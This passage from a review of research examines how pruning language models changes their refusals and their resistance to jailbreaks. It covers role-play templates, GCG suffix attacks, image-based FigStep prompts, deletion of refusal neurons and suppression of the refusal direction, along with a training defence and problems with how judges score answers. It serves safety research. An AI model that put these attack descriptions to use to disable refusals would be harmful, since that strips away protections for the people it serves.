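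At 50% sparsity, both versions of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100% on FigStep, but on the reading test the neutral version scored 68.9% and the safety-prompt version 81.4%. Because the safety tests contain only harmful requests, heavy pruning can produce excellent safety scores by making a model less capable. At this sparsity, the safety prompt helped mostly by preserving ability.

The researchers also pruned Qwen2-VL-7B six times, each time with a new calibration sample of 128. Safety varied modestly between runs at 20% sparsity, but considerably more at 50%. They didn't repeat this for Llama-2, so its 91.6% could be higher or lower than a typical run would give. The 16-point gap over the other methods may well remain with different samples, but gaps of two or three points between heavily pruned models probably mean little.

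### Training a model to refuse without its usual neurons

If refusal depends on a small part of the network, anyone who can edit the weights can easily disable it. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses pruning during training to make this harder. The method identifies the neurons on which a model's refusals most depend, then switches them off a few at a time while training the rest of the network to refuse. All of these neurons are switched back on at the end, so the finished model is no sparser than before and also has whatever new ways of refusing it learned.

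The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 pairs about safety, along with 1,000 harmless examples to preserve general ability. They then attacked the models in several ways. The first two columns below give a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and the third gives the average success rate across ten kinds of rewording, such as role play and appeals to authority.

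| Model | Deleting refusal neurons | Suppressing the refusal direction | Reworded requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

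The defence still worked fairly well when the attacker used three times as many rounds of deletion. The scores in the first column were then between 0.25 and 0.39, far below those of the original models. The paper does not cover fine-tuning on harmful examples, which the method was not designed to withstand.

Unlike most methods in this section, this one caused hardly any over-refusal. But the test was favourable, because it used 100 harmless requests from XSTest and the training data included the other 150. Scores on most tests of ability changed by less than 4 points, and truthfulness improved by 9 to 14 points.

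Ordinary training on the same data would also have improved safety, so Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested several variants on Gemma. Under an attack that deletes refusal neurons, training without pruning lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, switching off all the refusal neurons at once gave 0.38, and the full method gave 0.23. Training alone therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement, and the choice and timing of the pruning for most of the rest. They report the comparison only for this attack, so it is unknown how much pruning helped the model resist reworded requests.

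### Why ordinary compression is different

These methods improve safety by deleting particular weights. Suppose a model has one set of weights that supports harmful answers and another that supports refusal. A targeted method tries to delete all of the first set and none of the second. A method that removes 20% of the weights without regard to this distinction will, on average, remove about 20% of each set, which could make the model more or less safe. Ordinary compression methods such as Wanda and magnitude pruning aren't random, so they may remove more of one set than the other, but their scores don't favour safety.

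In the study of harmful generation, the researchers tested this point directly by deleting a random set of weights, with the same number from each matrix and nearly the same distribution of sizes as the targeted set. This did not reduce harmful answers in the same way, and neither did deleting the weights that ranked just below the targeted ones.

Safety-Potential Pruning allows a comparison at the sparsity engineers use in practice, with half the weights removed from each pruned version. The table gives the average share of safe answers on three jailbreak tests for models that read images. All versions, pruned or not, received the safety prompt.

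| Model | Dense | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Safety-Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 82.8 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.6 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.5 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 78.0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 87.8 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 94.1 |

The targeted method scored higher than the dense model in all five comparisons. At 50% sparsity, the ordinary methods scored higher in eight of fifteen comparisons and lower in seven. At 20%, they scored higher in seven, lower in seven and tied in one. Some of the gains at 50% may reflect lost ability, as they did with the neutral prompt.

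The most precise methods delete at most about 3% of the weights, and some delete far less. An engineer who wants a smaller model has to remove many more, and an ordinary pruning method selects weights by criteria unrelated to harm.

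## Which explanations fit the results

Removing half of a model's weights usually makes it refuse less. Light pruning, however, made Llama-2 refuse more jailbreak prompts and left refusals of plain requests about level in six newer models. There are six main explanations for these results:

- Pruning regularises the model, so unusual prompts distract it less.
- The pruned model is less able to follow a complex jailbreak or to write a harmful answer.
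- Refusal depends on a few weights, which ordinary calibration data doesn't protect.
- Pruning moves or weakens the refusal direction.
- Pruning disturbs close decisions, which then flip in both directions.
- The change comes from the detector or from a small sample.

No single explanation fits every result. Damage to refusal best explains most losses at 50% sparsity, while the gain in Llama-2 could come from regularisation or from a slight loss of ability.

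### Less distraction from unusual prompts

Hasan and colleagues propose that light pruning acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely and so helps it cope with unfamiliar input. A role-play template would therefore distract the pruned model less from the harmful request inside it. If they are right, light pruning should increase refusals of jailbreaks but not of plain requests. Other pruning methods should produce the same gain, but only in models that have learned to refuse, and the gain should disappear at higher sparsity.

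Their own results fit this explanation well. Llama-2 Chat had the most safety training and gained the most, Vicuna gained less, Mistral hardly changed, and Llama-2's gain was gone at 30% sparsity. The pruned Llama-2 also directed more attention between the words of the harmful request and less from those words to the template, and this shift peaked at 20% sparsity. The results for the six newer models don't contradict this explanation, because Li and colleagues gave them only plain requests.

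The idea that pruning has a general regularising effect gets some support from other methods. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, light magnitude pruning and SparseGPT also made Llama-2 somewhat safer on the same templates. But across five models that read images, light pruning lowered the average safety score as often as it raised it, and a general regularising effect should have raised it more often.

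Mistral's refusals may have stayed the same because pruning hardly changed the model, and not because it lacked safety training. At 20% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 3.1% in Llama-2 and 2.7% in Vicuna, but by less than 0.1% in Mistral. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, which hold about a fifth of the weights in each Mistral layer and a third in Llama-2. Vicuna's results in the Safety-Potential experiment are better evidence that safety training matters. Ordinary pruning clearly affected Vicuna, since its share of safe answers fell at 50% sparsity, but that share barely rose at 20%.

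### Loss of ability

A jailbreak template is hard for a small model to follow because the model has to stay in a role and also write a competent answer to the harmful request. A pruned model could fail at either task. If it loses track of the role, it may respond only to the harmful request and refuse it. If it can no longer write the answer, it will produce something irrelevant, wrong or incoherent.

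Both failures should become more common as sparsity rises. They should be worst in small models and with damaging methods such as magnitude pruning, and they should affect complex templates more than plain requests.

Hasan and colleagues rejected this explanation because their pruned models did nearly as well as the dense ones on standard tests. These are some of the scores for Llama-2:

| Test | Dense | 10% sparsity | 20% | 30% |
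|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Finding numbers in long documents (AltQA) | 52.2% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |

The timing is the best argument against loss of ability. Maths and document reading declined most between 20% and 30% sparsity. If lost ability were causing the refusals, they should have kept rising over that range, but they fell below the dense model's level. (Damage to refusal could have started there as well and hidden a further gain.)

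The scores at 20% are less conclusive, because none of these tests measures whether a model can follow a complicated instruction. Most are multiple-choice tests, which can miss losses in other abilities. In UNICOMP, the benchmark by von Rad and colleagues, 2:4 pruning with Wanda left Qwen-2.5-7B with 76% of its MMLU score but only 45% of its GSM8K score. Removing 20% of the attention weights does far less damage. But the dense models that Hasan and colleagues tested already gave less informative and less harmful answers in the more complex templates, so a small further loss of ability might matter there. Comparing refusals template by template would show whether the gain is concentrated in the complex ones.

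The scoring rule also makes loss of ability a less likely explanation, because it counts incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks. A model that tried to comply but could no longer write a useful answer would have looked no safer than before. Loss of ability could explain the extra refusals only if it made the model stop following the template and then refuse.

A slight loss of ability is hard to tell apart from regularisation, because either would reduce the jailbreak template's influence on the answer. For example, pruned Llama-2 assigned lower probability to the templates than the dense model did, even when both assigned the same probability to the harmful task itself. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as the pruned model being better at detecting unnatural text, but it could equally mean that the model has become slightly worse at handling such text.

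A simple control would be to put harmless tasks into the same ten templates. If pruning had reduced the model's ability to follow the templates, the model would drop the role or do the tasks badly. If pruning had regularised the model, it should do the tasks about as well as before.

The evidence that lost ability can make a model look safer is clearer with heavy pruning. When Elluru and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaVA, its coherent harmful answers became less common even though it refused less. However, lost ability can't explain why other models became more harmful. Egashira and colleagues judged answers by their content, and the share of harmful ones rose in all five models they pruned by half with Wanda. Qwen1.5-MoE also gave more harmful answers when Potraghloo and colleagues reduced the number of experts it used, although its knowledge score hardly fell.

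### Scoring incoherent answers

How a study scores incoherent answers can determine whether pruning seems to help or harm. Suppose that a dense model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 and gives harmful answers to the other 40. After pruning, it refuses 50, gives 30 harmful answers and writes 20 incoherent ones. These numbers are invented, but they give three different attack success rates for the same pruned model:

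| Incoherent answers count as | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 40/100 = 40% | (30 + 20)/100 = 50% |
| Refusal | 40/100 = 40% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Neither (excluded) | 40/100 = 40% | 30/80 = 37.5% |

Pruning makes the model look 10 points less safe if incoherent answers count as unsafe, 10 points safer if they count as safe, and slightly safer if they are excluded. Excluding them also assumes that they would otherwise have split between refusal and compliance in the same proportion as the rest. The clearest report would give all three counts: refusals fell from 60 to 50, harmful answers fell from 40 to 30, and 20 answers made no sense after pruning.

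Most of the refusal studies count incoherent responses as compliance, including those by Chhabra and Khalili, Li and colleagues, Dhoka and colleagues, and Hasan and colleagues. This rule can exaggerate the damage pruning does to safety or hide an improvement.

Other studies have the opposite problem, because their measures can count incoherent answers as safe. The Safety-Potential experiment counted an answer as a successful defence whenever Llama Guard 2 classified it as safe, which can easily happen with gibberish. Egashira and colleagues' harmfulness ratings and Xu and colleagues' toxicity scores should also be low for incoherent text. UNICOMP's judge could label an answer only as a safe refusal or as harmful, so incoherent answers could have moved the result in either direction. Only Elluru and colleagues counted incoherent answers separately.

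A finding is more convincing when the scoring rule tends to understate it. The extra refusals that Hasan and colleagues found at 20% sparsity and the extra harmful answers that Egashira and colleagues found at 50% are more convincing for this reason. The 60% attack success rate of Llama-2 after magnitude pruning, which may include broken answers, and the safety gains at 50% sparsity that rely on Llama Guard are less convincing.

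The scoring rules may also explain why Llama-2 seemed less safe at 30% attention sparsity in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, but safer with half its weights removed in the Safety-Potential experiment. If heavier pruning replaced some refusals and some harmful answers with useless text, measured safety would fall under Hasan and colleagues' rule and could rise under the Safety-Potential rule. The studies also pruned different parts of the model, so the scoring rules may be only part of the reason.

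Results for FigStep, which hides harmful text in images, show how strange the pattern can become. These are the shares of safe answers for two of the models, all with a safety prompt:

| Model and method | Dense | 20% sparsity | 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, magnitude | 82.0% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Wanda | 82.0% | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, magnitude | 78.0% | 57.4% | 96.6% |
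| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, Wanda | 78.0% | 57.0% | 94.4% |

As pruning increased, InstructBLIP became much less safe and then almost perfectly safe. Light pruning may have damaged refusal, and heavy pruning may then have destroyed the model's ability to read the hidden request. Ability scores for the same pruned versions could test this. LLaVA may have kept enough ability at 50% sparsity to answer the harmful requests.

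Some studies check whether the answers are usable. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) deleted the 10% of neurons most strongly linked to refusal in a small Llama model that they had trained to resist such attacks. A classifier counted only 16 successful attacks on 313 harmful requests, but a second model classified none of the 313 answers as valid, so the low attack success rate doesn't show that the model still refused.

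### Errors by detectors and judges

Measurement error should affect any model, pruned or not, and should depend more on the wording of the answers than on the amount of pruning. A false effect should shrink or reverse with a better judge. False effects should be most common for prompts that call for unusual answers, such as role play or another language.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how large the errors can be, even without pruning. They attacked three models with requests in languages that are rare in training data. The average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% by a model judge with more detailed instructions. Refusals in other languages may have lacked the keywords. Pruning could cause a milder version of this problem if it changes how a model words its refusals.

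Model judges can instead undercount compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), 152 answers in one collection complied with jailbreaks, according to the reference labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified only 8 of them, whereas gpt-oss-20b identified 151. The Llama judge missed all 26 answers to jailbreaks that used a fictional setting and 27 of the 29 answers to jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona. A judge like this would make almost every model look safe and could hide an increase in compliance after pruning.

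This is a concern for any study that uses role-play templates, but less so for Hasan and colleagues' study, because they trained their judge on answers to the same templates.

### Effects that small samples can explain

Small samples are the simplest explanation for some results. Hasan and colleagues ran GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, on ten requests per model. It succeeded on 4 with the dense Llama-2, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the drop to zero and suggest that stronger regularisation is needed against suffix attacks than against templates. But every model was tested on the same ten requests, so McNemar's paired test is more suitable, and it gives a p-value of 0.125. The return to 4 at 40% sparsity also makes a real effect less likely.

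They also put AdvBench requests into their ten templates, 5,720 prompts in all. Llama-2 failed to refuse 21 of these prompts before pruning, and 16, 14 and 25 at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. Safety rose and then fell, as in their main experiment, but there were very few failures. The p-value for the improvement at 20% is between 0.016 and 0.31, depending on how many of the same prompts succeeded against both the unpruned and pruned models. For the decline at 30%, it is at least 0.125.

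Other results are too large to explain this way, including the lost refusals in UNICOMP and the greater success of suffix attacks on Chhabra and Khalili's models after calibration on ordinary instructions.

### Close decisions

If pruning only flips decisions that were already close, more pruning and cruder pruning methods should both cause more flips. The flips should occur mainly on requests where the dense model was almost as likely to make the opposite decision.

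The results for light magnitude pruning fit this explanation well, since lost and gained refusals nearly balanced across the six models. Nguyen and colleagues add that an unpruned model that at first refused can give an unsafe answer when sampled repeatedly, so some refusals are close decisions.

Flips in both directions can change a model's overall refusal rate even when they are equally likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pruning flips 10% of a model's refusals and 10% of its other answers. A model that refused 90 of 100 requests loses 9 refusals and gains 1, so it now refuses 82. A model that refused 10 loses 1 and gains 9, so it now refuses 18. Random flips like these push the refusal rate towards 50%, so a well-trained model would refuse fewer plain requests even if pruning didn't affect refusals more than other answers.

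This makes it possible to calculate how much disturbance a loss would require. If r is the refusal rate before pruning and r′ the rate after it, the share of answers that must flip is

f = (r − r′) / (2r − 1)

Qwen-2.5-7B had the smallest loss in UNICOMP, from 91.0% to 85.9% with unstructured Wanda. A flip rate of about 6% would produce that loss, and Li and colleagues measured 9% for this model after much lighter pruning. So the loss is probably real, but it doesn't show that pruning damages refusal more than it damages other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.0% to 59.5% with 2:4 Wanda, which would require a flip rate of 37%. At 50%, the model would be choosing at random, so close decisions alone are unlikely to account for a loss that large.

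Random disturbance also doesn't fit the results for Hasan and colleagues' three models. Llama-2 gained the most, but random disturbance should have helped Mistral and Vicuna most, because they refused least often to begin with. Mistral and Vicuna might have had few decisions close enough to flip, but that wouldn't explain why Llama-2's flips went mainly towards refusal.

### Weights that calibration doesn't protect

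Wei and colleagues found that refusal can depend heavily on a small part of a model, as did Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. Wanda and SparseGPT may delete that part because their calibration text contains no harmful requests. If so, refusal should decline at a lower sparsity than general ability does, for plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. The decline should be largest in models whose refusals depend on the fewest weights, and calibrating on refusals should reduce it. This explanation can't be used to predict the effects of magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data.

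The strongest support comes from Chhabra and Khalili's comparison of calibration sets, in which models resisted attacks better after calibration on refusals. But refusal doesn't seem to decline before other abilities. In UNICOMP, von Rad and colleagues measured both in the same pruned models. The table shows how much of the dense Llama-3.1-8B's score each version kept.

| Version | Refusals of plain harmful requests | Instruction following | Reasoning |
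|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 90% | 73% | 40% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 92% | 88% | 48% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 68% | 44% | 31% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 79% | 52% | 30% |

All four versions kept more of their refusals than of their other abilities. The tests aren't equally hard, and a plain request for something dangerous may be so easy to recognise that a model still refuses it after heavy damage. Less damage is enough to make a model fail against jailbreaks, so unprotected weights may explain the losses under suffix attacks better than the losses on plain requests.

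This explanation also can't account for the extra refusals at 20% sparsity, since Wanda should have deleted refusal weights at that level too. Li and colleagues attribute the lost refusals in their experiment to the deletion of small weights, but that can't explain the refusals their models gained.

### A moved or weakened refusal direction

In Chhabra and Khalili's results, two versions of Llama-2 had almost equal shifts in the refusal direction but very different attack success rates. This contradicts the explanation that safety fell because the refusal direction moved, since the pruned models with the largest shifts should then be the least safe, whatever the pruning method.

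It is more plausible that pruning weakens the signal along the refusal direction. If so, refusal should fail first on prompts that already produce a weak signal, such as jailbreaks, and last on plainly worded harmful requests. Heavier pruning should weaken the signal further, and models that start with a strong signal should keep refusing at higher levels of pruning. Restoring the signal should also make a pruned model refuse again.

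Potraghloo and colleagues confirmed the last of these predictions in two models that used fewer experts than usual. The models kept all their weights, though, so the prediction still needs testing on a model pruned with Wanda or magnitude pruning.

A weaker signal doesn't explain why light pruning made Llama-2 refuse more templates. For that, pruning would have to strengthen the signal on those prompts, which is possible but untested.

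### Explanations that agree and explanations that conflict

The table below compares the six explanations with five results. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Llama-2, 20% Wanda: more refusals on templates | Six models, 20% magnitude: little net change on plain requests | Llama and Qwen, 50%: fewer refusals of plain requests | Llama-2 and Llama-3, 50% Wanda: suffixes work better | Four small models, layers removed: harder to tell unsafe from harmless |
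|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less distraction | Fits | Fits | – | – | – |
| Lost ability | Possible | Fits | Partly | Unlikely | Partly |
| Unprotected weights | Conflicts | – | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| Weaker refusal direction | Conflicts | – | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Close decisions | Unlikely | Fits | Small losses only | Unlikely | Partly |
| Detector or small sample | Unlikely | Fits | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partly |

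Several of these explanations can be true at once because they describe different stages of the same process. Pruning deletes weights that refusal depends on, which weakens the signal along the refusal direction, and the model first stops refusing the requests it had barely refused before. Regularisation can also have an effect at low sparsity, but this damage can outweigh it at higher sparsity. That would produce the rise and fall that Hasan and colleagues saw and *Compressed but Compromised?* also reports. Measurement errors can add to any of these effects or hide them.

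Other pairs of explanations make different predictions. For light pruning with Wanda and ordinary calibration data, regularisation predicts more refusals of jailbreaks, while the loss of unprotected weights predicts fewer. Regularisation should help models that already refuse often, whereas random flips should mostly help those that rarely refuse. Regularisation and lost ability both predict more refusals on complex templates, but only lost ability predicts worse answers to harmless tasks in those templates.

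Existing experiments can't settle these questions because they rarely measure harmful answers and the relevant abilities in the same pruned model. UNICOMP measures both for plain requests, but its jailbreak scores are doubtful. The Safety-Potential experiment used jailbreak templates, but the only abilities it measured in Llama-2 were logical inference and elementary science. A better experiment would prune Llama-2 to several sparsities, calibrating once on ordinary data and once on refusals. It would then give every version harmful and harmless tasks, both as plain requests and inside the templates, and count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.
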